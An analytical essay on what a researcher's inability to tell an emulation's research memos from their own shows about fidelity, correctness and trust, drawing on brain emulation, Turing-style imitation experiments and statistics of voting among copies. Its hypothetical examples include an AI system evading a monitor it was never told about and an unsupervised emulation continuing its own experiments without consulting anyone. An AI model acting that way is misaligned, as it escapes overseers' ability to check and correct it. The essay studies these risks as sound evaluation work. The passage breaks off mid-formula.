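# What it certifies when a researcher cannot tell an emulation's work from their own

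## The emulated researcher and the claim a pass is used to support

An emulated researcher is a computer system built to produce the research that one particular living person would produce. That person is the original, and the system is the emulation. The idea comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some in the field would like far more skilled work than living researchers can supply. Engineers could create an emulation by scanning the original's brain and running a model of it on a computer, or by training a machine-learning model on what the original has written and decided.

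Someone has to check whether the emulation is any good, and the researcher it emulates is an obvious person to ask. The researcher looks at a mix of their own work and the emulation's, with the names removed, and tries to tell which is which. The emulation passes if the researcher does no better than chance. People would like to use a pass to support a much bigger claim, that the emulation can do alignment research without anyone rechecking its work.

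### A model of a scanned brain

Neuroscientists use "emulation" strictly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, reserve it for a model that copies the brain's internal mechanisms, which should let it behave like that brain even in situations nobody recorded. A model trained on someone's papers would not meet that standard. Alignment proposals depend mostly on the output, though, so in them the word can cover both kinds of model.

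*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field. Its executive summary, which the forum post *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reprints, lists what a builder must be able to do: record brain activity, reconstruct the brain's wiring, and model the brain digitally. Max Schons, who co-wrote the survey, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, wiring that changes as the brain is active, some cells other than neurons, and systems such as hormones. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

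In 2024, a team at Fudan University made the closest attempt at a human-scale emulation, simulating 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of brain time took some ten hours to compute. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of an author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have had. Although the model used data from a particular person's brain, nobody would expect it to write research memos.

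Research on fruit flies is further along. The 2024 map of a female fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that such a map doesn't show how strong the signal is at a connection or how learning changes it. The modellers who turned the map into a working program gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each one. When researchers tested the program's predictions on live flies, some were right and others were wrong.

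In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined that program to a virtual fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. But the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), states that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the team chose by hand how brain signals should drive the body. Two weeks later, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington wired a simulated nematode worm's nervous system to a fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The worm experiment is a problem for anyone planning to judge an emulation by its outputs, because it showed that a realistic walk is little evidence of whose brain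 is producing it.

Brain maps keep improving. On 3 September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons. Mapping all of its connections is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible at present, according to a 2026 review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*. Schons expects the first human brain emulation within decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives about the same estimate. Both estimates could be wrong by a lot in either direction, but an emulated researcher of this kind does not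 exist in late 2026 and is not close.

### A model of a person's record

The other route is to imitate a person's recorded behavior without emulating their brain. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post in circulation by 2019, describes its simplest form. A developer puts a group of people in a house with a computer, shows them things, and records what they type in response. The developer then trains a model to predict the typing and, once the predictions are good enough, freezes the model and runs it. For a single researcher, the record would be papers, notebooks, code, reviews of other people's work and, if someone kept track, decisions about which ideas to drop.

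Most of the technology for this exists. Schons notes that modern language models can finish a sentence as a human would without being built like a brain. A developer could train such a model further on one person's writings, and it would very likely sound like that person. It is much less clear whether it would also make that person's research judgments on a new problem. Prose style is evident in every paragraph a researcher writes, but researchers often don't write down why they abandoned a promising idea in its second week. This kind of emulation is therefore far nearer than a scanned brain, but one that can write a passable memo may still not be a dependable researcher, and it is hard to estimate how close it is to becoming one.

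Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a related worry. One argued that making an imitation accurate enough to be safe takes more data about particular people than building a capable AI system does, so dangerous AI could well arrive first. The post's proposer replied that the imitation only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. That answer seems better suited to routine work than to research, where the situations that matter are ones the person has not met yet. The same commenter added that training a system purely to predict a human doesn't separate the parts worth predicting from the rest, so some of the system's capacity goes to modelling biases and characteristic slips along with the reasoning.

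### Why anyone wants one

*Just Imitate Humans?* gives two practical reasons. Imitations could run much faster than a human thinks, and there could be very many of them. A hundred copies at ten times human speed would do a thousand researcher-years of work in a year. That speed is still hypothetical for scanned brains. Linssen and Koene expect that an emulation could run at almost any multiple of real time given enough computing power, but the Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than real time on a supercomputer. Models trained on text do not have this limitation.

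An ordinary AI system would also offer speed and copies, so they can't be the whole case for emulation. Emulation has the further attraction of thinking like a human, and one whom people already know and trust. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an emulated human would be an aligned or mostly aligned general AI "in a sense". The essay still opposes the research, and one of the large risks it lists is that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Schons started working on brain emulation in the hope of making AI systems act on human values, but writes that he is now less certain of that assumption, given how fast AI is developing. Another objection, which also came up under *Just Imitate Humans?*, is that humans are not reliably safe in extreme circumstances, so a good copy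 of one would not be either.

These doubts are about whether a perfect emulation would be worth having. A lab that wanted one anyway would need a way to tell a good emulation from a bad one.

### The original as judge

Linssen and Koene describe dozens of candidate tests, from measures of how neurons fire to assessments of memory, planning and professional aptitude, and conclude that no universally accepted set exists. Carboncopies, the foundation where both work, responded to the fly announcement by calling for careful definitions and agreed success criteria.

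Without such criteria, the original is the natural person to ask, because they should be the most likely to notice when a memo differs slightly from what they would write. Colleagues see a researcher's finished papers, but the original also knows which arguments they would find too weak to write down, which approaches they tried and dropped, and how sure they have to be before they write "clearly". They also know the subject, so an emulation that copied only the vocabulary would not convince them.

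With present methods, a person whose whole brain was scanned would not be alive to judge the emulation, because wiring data comes from dead tissue cut into very thin slices. A living original could judge a scanned emulation only if someone found a way to collect enough detail without destroying the brain. The Warwick researchers have something similar in mind with their "digital twin", a model of one person's brain that stays connected to the living brain through new measurements. A model trained on a written record avoids this problem and is easier to picture.

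Suppose an alignment researcher receives 40 short research memos, each answering a question that comes up in the job, such as whether a proposed method of monitoring an AI system has a flaw. The researcher wrote 20 of them, long enough ago to have forgotten doing so, and the developers kept those 20 out of the emulation's training data. The emulation wrote the other 20, on the same kind of questions and with the same background material. An assistant removes names and dates, puts all the memos in one format and shuffles them. The researcher marks each memo "mine" or "not mine" and doesn't learn the score until the end. Guessing would get about 20 right. If the researcher does no better than guessing, the emulation passes, though it takes some arithmetic to work out how far from 20 a score must be to distinguish it from guessing.

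### Faithful, correct, trustworthy

The argument for relying on the emulation after a pass is roughly that the lab already acts on the researcher's memos, and the person best placed to tell the emulation's memos from the researcher's cannot do it, so the lab may act on the emulation's memos too. This is reasonable if the two sets of memos really are interchangeable, because the emulation's are then as good as the researcher's. But a lab can easily move from "as good as the researcher's" to "right", and then to "safe to leave alone", even though these are separate claims.

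Fidelity is how closely the emulation's outputs match what the original would have produced. A pass bears directly on fidelity, but Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging how faithful a brain emulation is, and 40 memos are a much narrower test than the ones they have in mind.

Correctness is whether an output is right, whoever produced it. Linssen and Koene distinguish it from fidelity with the example of dyslexia. If the original has dyslexia, a faithful emulation should have it too, and one that spelled perfectly would be a worse copy. The emulation's memos can likewise be faithful but wrong. Suppose the researcher wrongly believes that an AI system cannot evade a monitor it has never been told about, and one of the memos relies on that belief to approve a monitoring scheme. The researcher agrees with every line and marks the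 memo "mine", so it counts towards the pass even though the scheme is flawed.

The emulation is trustworthy if it is reasonable to rely on its work without rechecking it, which requires competence and sound motives under the conditions of actual use. Suppose this time that outside experts check all 20 of the emulation's memos and find no mistakes. The lab then lets the emulation run by itself for a month and start its own experiments. In the second week it gets a result it doesn't understand. The researcher would have stopped and called a colleague. The emulation carries on, because writing a one-page answer to a set question never required it to stop. Neither the pass nor the experts' check covered this case, so the lab was wrong to leave the emulation alone even though every memo was faithful and correct.

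A real judge can also fail in more ordinary ways. The original might claim the best memos as their own out of vanity, or decide from a familiar turn of phrase before following the argument. These failures matter in practice, and better procedure can reduce them. From here on, we assume they don't occur and that the original reads every memo carefully, reports honestly, and decides only on the substance. Even then, the verdict leaves a good deal open.

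The emulation can make the same mistakes the original would make, and these add to the resemblance. Either author's memo can also contain flaws that the original does not notice when reading. The lab will want to use the emulation on problems harder than any the original can solve, where the original has no work of their own to compare and may be unable to follow the answer. A question on which a wrong answer would do serious harm, or be impossible to undo, may be nothing like the 40 in the pile. The two authors can also write the same memo for different reasons.

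## What a pass measures

The result of the 40-memo test is the number of memos the researcher labelled correctly. We can use that number to calculate a limit on how far the emulation's memos can differ from the researcher's. The limit is very loose with only 40 memos, and it covers only differences the researcher can see.

### From a score to a distance

Suppose each memo is equally likely to come from either author. Let a be the share of their own memos that the researcher marks "mine", and b the share of the emulation's memos that they mark "mine". They are right about their own memos at rate a and about the emulation's at rate 1 − b. Their overall success rate is the average of the two, ½ + (a − b)/2. The distinguishing advantage, d, is the success rate minus one half:

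d = (a − b)/2

A researcher who marks 70% of their own memos and 50% of the emulation's as "mine" is right 60% of the time, so d is 0.1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect sorting gives 0.5. Marking everything "mine" or everything "not mine" also gives 0. The emulation can therefore pass even if the researcher never believed that they wrote its memos.

The advantage describes one judge. To describe how different the two authors are, whoever is reading, statisticians use the total variation distance. Take any set of possible memos, such as all those that recommend approval, and compare how often each author produces a memo in that set. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any choice of set can give. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) writes it, for human text H and machine text M, as

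TV(H, M) = max over E of |P(H falls in E) − P(M falls in E)|

It is 0 if the two authors produce every memo equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same memo.

The memos a judge would mark "mine" form a set. The difference a − b is the gap for that set, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance, and d cannot exceed half of it. A judge reaches this limit by marking a memo "mine" exactly when the original is the more likely author. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that no detector can beat one that compares likelihoods this way. Real judges don't know the likelihoods, and most will fall short of this limit.

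Suppose memos differ only in their verdict. The original approves 50% of proposals, rejects 30% and asks for more evidence on 20%. The emulation approves 50%, rejects 10% and asks for more evidence on 40%. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the best possible judge would be right 60% of the time. A judge who looked only at whether a memo approved the proposal would be right half the time. The emulation would pass with that judge even though it rejects proposals a third as often as the original does, a difference that would matter to a lab using it to screen safety schemes.

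One judge's result is therefore a lower bound on the difference. If the researcher succeeds with advantage d, the two authors differ by at least 2d. If the researcher does no better than chance, the authors may be identical, or the researcher may have missed what separates them.

### Why nobody can test for equality

A lab would prefer the stronger result that no judge of any kind could tell the emulation from the researcher. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues define this condition formally in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) and point out that there is no good way to test it, because the two would have to behave alike in infinitely many contexts.

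Restricting the test to a single question doesn't help much. In *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) worked out how many samples a tester needs to tell whether two sources are the same or differ by some fixed amount. With n possible outputs, the number grows as n to the power 2/3. If writing a memo involves only 100 choices with two options each, there are about 10^30 possible memos, and the tester would need on the order of 10^20 samples. Showing that two sources are close, rather than exactly equal, takes even more samples. That number grows as n/log n, which here is about 10^28.

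These are worst-case figures, for sources the tester knows nothing about in advance. Memos are highly structured, and a tester who knew which features mattered could manage with far fewer. But someone has to pick the features, and the result then holds only for judges who look at them.

Finding a difference is much easier than ruling one out, provided the judge gets enough material from one author at a time. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* both use the fact that the distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. Suppose a researcher identifies the author of a single memo correctly about 60% of the time, whichever author wrote it, and makes independent errors. Given 20 memos by one author, they would name that author correctly about 81% of the time by going with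 the majority of their guesses. With 100 memos, they would be correct about 98% of the time. So a researcher who could barely sort a shuffled pile might well notice something off after a month of reading only the emulation's work.

### What a pass does certify

A pass can still support a definite claim about properties the researcher is able to recognise. Take the use of an undefined technical term, and suppose it occurs in a fraction f of the researcher's memos and a fraction g of the emulation's. The proof has three lines:

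1. A judge who marked a memo "not mine" whenever it had the property, and "mine" otherwise, would be right at a rate of ½(1 − f) + ½g, which equals ½ + (g − f)/2.
2. The researcher can see the property and would use it if it helped, so their own success rate, ½ + d, is at least as high as that.
3. Hence g − f is at most 2d. Swapping the two labels in the first line gives the same limit on f − g.

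The frequency of any such property differs between the two authors' memos by at most 2d, where d is the researcher's true advantage. If d is 0.02, no property the researcher can see and use, whether a turn of phrase, a skipped step or a readiness to approve things, differs in frequency by more than four percentage points. Unlike a checklist, the bound covers all these properties together, including any that nobody thought to list.

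The argument assumes that the researcher recognises the property wherever it occurs, so flaws they cannot see fall outside the bound. It also assumes that they know which author the property indicates. A researcher who doesn't know how often they leave terms undefined might notice undefined terms in a third of the texts and not know which author to attribute them to. They can't learn this during the test because they don't see their score until the end. If they choose the wrong author, they will score below half. A score far below half shows that the sources differ and that the researcher has the labels backwards, so a lab shouldn't count it as a pass.

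The second line also requires the researcher to weigh their cues sensibly. Someone who notices an undefined term but trusts a stronger, misleading impression instead may do worse than the simple rule. The frequencies f and g are also for the kind of question in the pile, which may not include the rare questions that matter most.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound limits only the difference between the researcher's work and the emulation's, so an emulation that skips a necessary step as often as the researcher does can still pass perfectly.

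### The arithmetic of 40 memos

The bound uses the researcher's true advantage, meaning the one they would show over an unlimited number of memos, but the lab has only an estimate. Suppose the researcher gets exactly 20 of the 40 right, the best possible result for the emulation. If the memos are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 34% to 66%. The true d could therefore be as high as 0.16, and 2d as high as 0.32. A flaw that the researcher recognises in 5% of their own memos could then be present in up to 37% of the emulation's.

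With a pile this small, an emulation will usually pass even if the researcher can distinguish its work from their own moderately well. Someone who guesses throughout will get between 14 and 26 right about 96% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard only a score of 27 or more is evidence that the researcher can tell the two apart. A researcher whose true success rate is 60% would score 26 or lower about four times in five.

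Mitropolsky and colleagues note that the standard error of a success rate measured on n trials is at most 1/(2√n), so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many memos. The table assumes that the researcher gets exactly half of the memos right.

| Memos in the test | Largest plausible d | Largest plausible gap in a recognisable property | Ceiling for a flaw found in 5% of the original's memos |
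|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.16 | 32 points | 37% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 20 points | 25% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 10 points | 15% |
| 1,500 | 0.025 | 5 points | 10% |
| 38,000 | 0.005 | 1 point | 6% |

Getting the gap down to five points thus takes about 1,500 memos. At half an hour each, reading them would take the researcher 750 hours, or roughly 19 working weeks. About half the memos would have to be the researcher's own work, old enough that the researcher has forgotten them and absent from the training data. Few people have written 750 such memos, and those who have would be withholding from the emulation much of the material that could make it a good copy.

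If the lab is worried about one particular flaw, asking the researcher to look for it works better than the blind test. If they find no case in the emulation's 20 memos, the same 95% standard puts the flaw's true frequency at 17% or less, compared with 37% or less from the blind test. The blind test is still worth running because it might pick up a difference nobody had thought of.

### When the imitated system is the judge

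Mitropolsky and colleagues have run a similar test with language models, though no one has run it with an emulated researcher. In their Generalized Turing Test, one model imitates another, and a fresh copy of the imitated model is the judge. The judge converses with a partner that is equally likely to be the imitator or another copy of itself, then gives a verdict. Mitropolsky and colleagues define the distinguishing advantage as above. Their main experiment had 2,160 trials on nine models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the much smaller Ministral 8B, with 25 to 40 trials for each pairing of imitator and partner.

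Conversation length made a large difference. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time with three or more. With the roles reversed, Gemini went from being right 20% of the time to between 70% and 80% by three to five turns. The runs were small, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but changes this large are unlikely to be noise.

A researcher reading finished memos can't ask any questions. The results suggest that many emulations that pass on memos would fail if the original could ask a few follow-up questions. A test with follow-up questions is hard to run with a person, because half the conversations have to be with the original and there is no second copy of the researcher to give the answers. The researcher could answer a set of questions months in advance and then judge those answers alongside the emulation's. That would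 be better than memos alone, but the researcher couldn't choose each question in light of the last answer, which is the main advantage of conversation.

Extra turns helped strong judges but not weak ones. Gemini fooled Ministral 8B nearly every time, however long they talked. The published counts also show that an imitator can come close to passing either because the judge accepts almost everything or because it rejects almost everything. Ministral accepted its own copies in 25 of 25 trials and an imitation by Qwen3 32B in 23 of 25, for an advantage d of 0.04. GPT-5.4 accepted its own copies in only 7 of 39 trials and Gemini's imitation in 2 of 38, for a d of about 0.06. A human researcher who is hard on their past self could easily behave like GPT-5.4. A lab should therefore report a and b separately, since the overall score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

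One variation of the test bears on the assumption that the judge will use whatever cues they can see. In the ordinary version, Claude caught Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40 trials. Mitropolsky and colleagues then told the judge to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question of substance. Claude caught the imitation in only 1 of 25 trials, although it still recognised its own copies every time. Claude's advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.02, even though the imitator's instructions were the same. Encouraging Claude to ask harder questions raised detection to only 5 of 25 trials.

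If the researcher judges only on substance, the 2d bound likewise covers only the differences of substance they notice, and the emulation can pass more easily. There is a good case for judging this way, since a lab should care more about a missed flaw than about punctuation. But I would want to see the result with and without the restriction. If the researcher can tell the memos apart only when allowed to consider style, the lab learns that the emulation isn't an exact copy but not whether the remaining difference matters.

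The team also let some imitators question a copy of the target before the test. After this questioning, Claude essentially could not detect Gemini's imitation of it, which it could clearly detect otherwise. In runs that limited the number of questions, a single question was enough. But questioning made Gemini worse at imitating Mistral Large, and Ministral worse at imitating Qwen. The team read ten transcripts from pairs where questioning had hurt and found that the imitator had sometimes reduced the target to a checklist or a caricature. An emulation trained on a researcher's whole record should do better than these models because it has had far more exposure to its target, though it might also exaggerate the researcher's habits in a way the researcher would spot.

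Exposure can also decide the outcome when ability is equal. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a judge who asks for a password that every copy of the judge knows. An imitator passes perfectly if it has had a chance to ask for the password beforehand and otherwise fails, however capable it is. A researcher might accidentally set a similar test and catch the emulation because it doesn't know the office nickname for a project. That failure would be very little evidence of how well the emulation does research.

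A lab that updates its emulation often would be safer testing each new version against the original than against the previous version, although the latter would spare the researcher another set of memos. Total variation distances can add up, so ten updates that each move the emulation by 0.02 could leave it 0.2 away from where it started. Results that depend on a judge are less predictable. In the nine-model experiment, at the strictest threshold, A passed against C in just under 60% of the cases where A had passed against B and B against C.

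### What the judge may inspect

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) takes a middle course between trusting one judge and trying to satisfy every possible judge. It requires a system to pass a whole class of judges, such as every computation up to a certain size. The systems are programs that assign a probability to a yes-or-no event, such as a patient surviving for five years. A judge receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw using the program's probability. The program passes if every judge in the class accepts the two kinds of outcome at rates that differ by no more than ε. Since ε limits a − b, it corresponds to 2d here.

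They rank these guarantees by what the judge may inspect, using the example of a medical board auditing the program:

- The board sees only files and outcomes.
- It also sees the probability the program gave for each of those patients.
- It can ask the program about any patient it likes, including invented ones.
- It can read the program's code.

The 40-memo test ranks lowest here because the researcher sees finished work on questions that someone else chose. If the researcher could put their own questions to the emulation, the test would be at the third level. Reading the code corresponds to examining the emulation's internal states, which is more relevant to its motives than to whether its memos match.

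Passing is much harder when judges can question the program freely. At the lower two levels, Dwork and colleagues can always build a passing program that is not much larger than the judges it has to satisfy. With free questioning, the size of the program their method builds grows exponentially in 1/ε². They also show that, under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient program can pass in some cases. They conclude that auditors should at the very least be able to query the algorithms they audit. These results concern yes-or-no predictions and do not transfer directly to research memos, but they suggest the same conclusion as the experiments with extra turns.

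The same work gives an example of a system that passes but is badly wrong. Suppose it is already settled which patients will survive, and exactly half will, but no feasible computation can work out which half from their files. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass. Its answer is wrong for every patient, since the true probability is either 0 or 1, and it would not help a doctor decide whom to treat first.

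Suppose a researcher rejects 30% of monitoring schemes, each after two days of analysis, and explains each rejection in a memo. The emulation also rejects 30%, but picks them more or less at random and writes a memo giving a plausible reason for each. A researcher who spends half an hour on a memo may be unable to tell which rejections came from real analysis. With two days per memo, they probably could. The lab should therefore record how long the researcher had with each memo, because a pass after a quick read rules out much less than a pass after a slow one.

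### Passing as some human and passing as a particular one

The best-known recent result on machines passing for people is about a different question. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, a judge chatted by text with a person and a language model at the same time and then had to pick out the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time when the models were told to play a certain character. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

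*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the judges were students and online volunteers, that the first chats lasted five minutes, and that the character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. In a repeat with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Most judges made small talk. They tended to judge someone human because of small typing errors, gaps in knowledge or an informal manner.

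None of this required the models to match a particular person. The judges didn't know the person at the other end, and the models weren't trying to copy that person. An introverted young person who uses slang well is a believable human but would be a poor imitation of most alignment researchers. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. A model could pass it every time without ever producing a memo that a given researcher might have written.

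The 73% figure also illustrates how judges can score too low for a pass in the sense used here. They identified the real human only 27% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They had detected a real difference between the two but mistaken which one was human. A judge who knew this and chose whichever partner seemed less human would have been right about three times in four.

One finding does carry over to a test in which the original researcher is the judge. The students did slightly better than the online volunteers, and the UC San Diego researchers suggest this was because students could ask each other about shared experiences and the campus. That explanation is a guess, but it fits the idea that a judge does better the more they know about the person being imitated, which was the reason for choosing the original researcher as judge.

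## Errors the original would also make

A memo that repeats one of the researcher's own mistakes counts towards a pass, like the one that approved the flawed monitoring scheme.

### "Would I have written this?" and "Is this right?"

A researcher might wrongly believe that an AI system cannot evade a monitor it has never been told about. Each memo the researcher's emulation writes can be like or unlike what the researcher would have written, and it can also be right or wrong.

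| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Like the original** | Finds a flaw the researcher would have found. Marked "mine", which helps the emulation pass. | Approves a scheme because the system doesn't know about the monitor. Marked "mine", which helps the emulation pass. |
| **Unlike the original** | Points out that the system could work out for itself that a monitor exists. Marked "not mine", which hurts. | Makes an algebra mistake the researcher never makes. Marked "not mine", which hurts. |

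A pass rewards both cells in the top row and penalises both in the bottom row. The column makes no difference.

Correcting an error in the emulation can even make it fail the test. Suppose a mistaken belief affects 20% of the researcher's memos, and the developers remove only that belief from the emulation. If half the memos in the test are the researcher's, the researcher could identify the author 60% of the time by marking a memo "mine" when it relies on the belief and "not mine" otherwise. Developers who keep adjusting the emulation until it passes would have to put the belief back.

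The lab could ask the researcher "Is this right?" about each memo instead of "Would I have written this?" That helps with slips. A researcher who tends to drop minus signs may notice a missing one and say the memo is wrong, even though they could easily have made the same mistake. The new question doesn't help with a mistaken belief, because the researcher uses the belief to check memos as well as to write them. They will answer yes to both questions, and the lab will find the error only by asking someone who doesn't share the belief.

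### A language model of Daniel Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an experiment quite close to the 40-memo test. Its subject was the philosopher Daniel Dennett, known for his work on consciousness and free will, who cooperated with the project. In March 2022 the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an existing language model, by training it further on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote short answers to ten philosophical questions, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the model. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but did not select for quality.

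The judges were 25 experts on Dennett's work, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of it, plus 302 readers of a philosophy blog and 98 online participants. Dennett himself was not a judge. For each question, the judges saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the model's four and had to pick his, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The team predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time, but they were right 51% of the time. The blog readers scored 48%. The online participants, who only had to find the "actual human philosopher", scored 24%, close to chance.

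The model did not pass, since the experts did far better than guessing. Part of their success came from a superficial cue in how the answers named other philosophers. Dennett called David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry" when answering questions about them, while the model nearly always used surnames. 80% of the experts identified Dennett's answer to the Chalmers question, and 76% identified his answer to the Fodor question. The model also wrote some bad answers. One of the two that the experts rated lowest compared treating chimpanzees humanely with treating a stone well.

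On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. One question asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts picked the model's answer that some existing robots already have them. Eight picked another of the model's answers, one picked a third, and only five picked Dennett's answer, that today's smart machines lack beliefs because they can't act on them. On free will, eleven experts chose one of the model's answers and eight chose Dennett's.

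The most popular robot answer and Dennett's contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong, but nobody in the experiment had to say which. The experts guessed which answer was Dennett's and then rated how much each one resembled what he might say. Both tasks measure likeness, so if the model had reproduced an error that runs through Dennett's books, it would have done well on both.

GPT-3 was weak by current standards, its answers were only a paragraph long, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues assume that experts could have told it from the person it imitated in a real conversation. A current model would probably fool more experts. That would make it a better likeness, but it wouldn't show whether the views it had learned were true.

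### When the original has changed their mind

Eric Schwitzgebel returned to the robot question in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), named after the team's nickname for the model. He argues that the experts were not poor judges. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for the view that a thing has beliefs if people can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational believer. On that view, chess computers have beliefs. Dennett was much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career, but his later writing was a small part of the training data. The model gave the answer that fitted most of his career, and the experts recognised it.

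It isn't clear how far Dennett's view had changed. In July 2022 he told the team he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still insisted that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort and that people can usefully attribute beliefs to them. So even the answer Dennett wrote himself was an imperfect guide to what he thought that year.

Schwitzgebel describes a digital replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. One of the model's free-will answers mentions *Freedom Evolves* as a book that will appear next year, although it came out in 2003. One expert still picked that answer as Dennett's.

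The 40-memo test has the same difficulty because it must use memos the researcher wrote long enough ago to have forgotten. Suppose the researcher gave up the mistaken belief about monitors last year. The belief still appears in both their old memos and the emulation's, so spotting it doesn't help them tell the two apart. The emulation can then pass as the researcher of three years ago, even though the lab wants the researcher's current judgment.

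A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested giving more weight to recent writing. Schwitzgebel thought this should be possible but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text can give strange or unstable results. Few researchers have written as much as Dennett, so the risk is greater for most of them. After the test, the lab could at least ask the researcher to go through the old memos and list everything they would now take back.

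A list of the original's errors would soon be out of date. Aaron Zimmerman, a commenter, suggested that Dennett changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. A frozen emulation will keep making an error after the original has corrected it. If the developers let it keep learning, it may correct the error too, or it may reach conclusions that the original never held and the test never covered.

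### A hundred and one copies

Groups of people often correct individual mistakes by voting. An emulation is easy to copy, but a vote among copies that always give the same answer cannot correct its errors. Suppose the researcher is right 85% of the time about whether a monitoring scheme is safe. If 101 colleagues are each right 85% of the time and make their errors independently, the chance that most of them are wrong about a given scheme is less than one in 10^16. A majority of 101 such copies is right 85% of the time, as often as one copy.

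Most real groups fall between these extremes. Score each judgment 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that any one judgment is right, and r the average correlation between the scores of two judges. The average score of N judges then has the following variance, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why majority votes can fail:

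Var = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)r]

If r is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If r is 1, N cancels out and the variance stays at p(1 − p), the same as for a single judge. For any r in between, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)r.

The formula also gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance. This effective number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which *Hidden Clones* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by Kish, and it can never exceed 1/r. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1, 101 judges are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above ten.

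Copies of an emulation can disagree because language models usually have some randomness in their output. Suppose each copy is right 92% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions, but only 22% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the belief about monitors misleads it. Its overall accuracy is then 85%. A majority of 101 copies will be right on practically all of the ordinary questions and wrong on practically all of the others, so voting raises accuracy to 90%, and even a million copies would not raise it further. The correlation between the copies' errors in this example is about 0.35, which makes the 101 copies equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

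According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as any one model is sampled more times, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting removes the copies' random slips but not their shared beliefs. In the example, about 79 of the 101 copies would endorse the wrong answer on a typical question of the bad kind, and a lab could easily mistake that for a strong consensus.

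### What an echo adds

Alvin Goldman asks a similar question about human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to show that hearing that a thousand followers agree shouldn't make an outsider more confident, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

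Let H be the claim that a monitoring scheme is safe, and suppose the researcher approves 85% of safe schemes and 15% of unsafe ones. The researcher's approval multiplies the odds of H by

P(researcher approves, given H) / P(researcher approves, given not-H) = 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7

If the odds were even beforehand, the scheme is now 85% likely to be safe. A second judge's approval multiplies the odds again, by

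P(second approves, given researcher approves and H) / P(second approves, given researcher approves and not-H)

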